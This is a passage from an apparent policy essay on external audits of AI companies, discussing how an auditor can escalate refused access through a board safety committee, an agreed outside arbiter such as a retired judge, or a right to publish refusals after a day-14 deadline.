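The committee step depends on directors who can overrule the executives and might be willing to. OpenAI's nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the operating company's directors and can also remove them, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Its Safety and Security Committee is therefore backed by a powerful board, although that board shares most of its members with the operating company's board. At a company where the founder controls the board, or all the directors are executives, the committee would probably also refuse access.

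Such a company could instead let an outside person decide, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser. Both sides would choose this person before the work began, and the company would agree to follow the decision. A founder who dislikes outside supervision may not accept this, but one who is confident that their refusals are reasonable has less to fear from it.

If the company won't accept an outside decision-maker, the auditor should drop the committee step and insist on the right to publish. In the earlier example, the executive would have until day 14 to answer. On day 15, the auditor could publish the refusal and state which claim it could no longer check. If the company won't agree to that either, the auditor may have to keep a refusal secret, and it should probably turn down the job.
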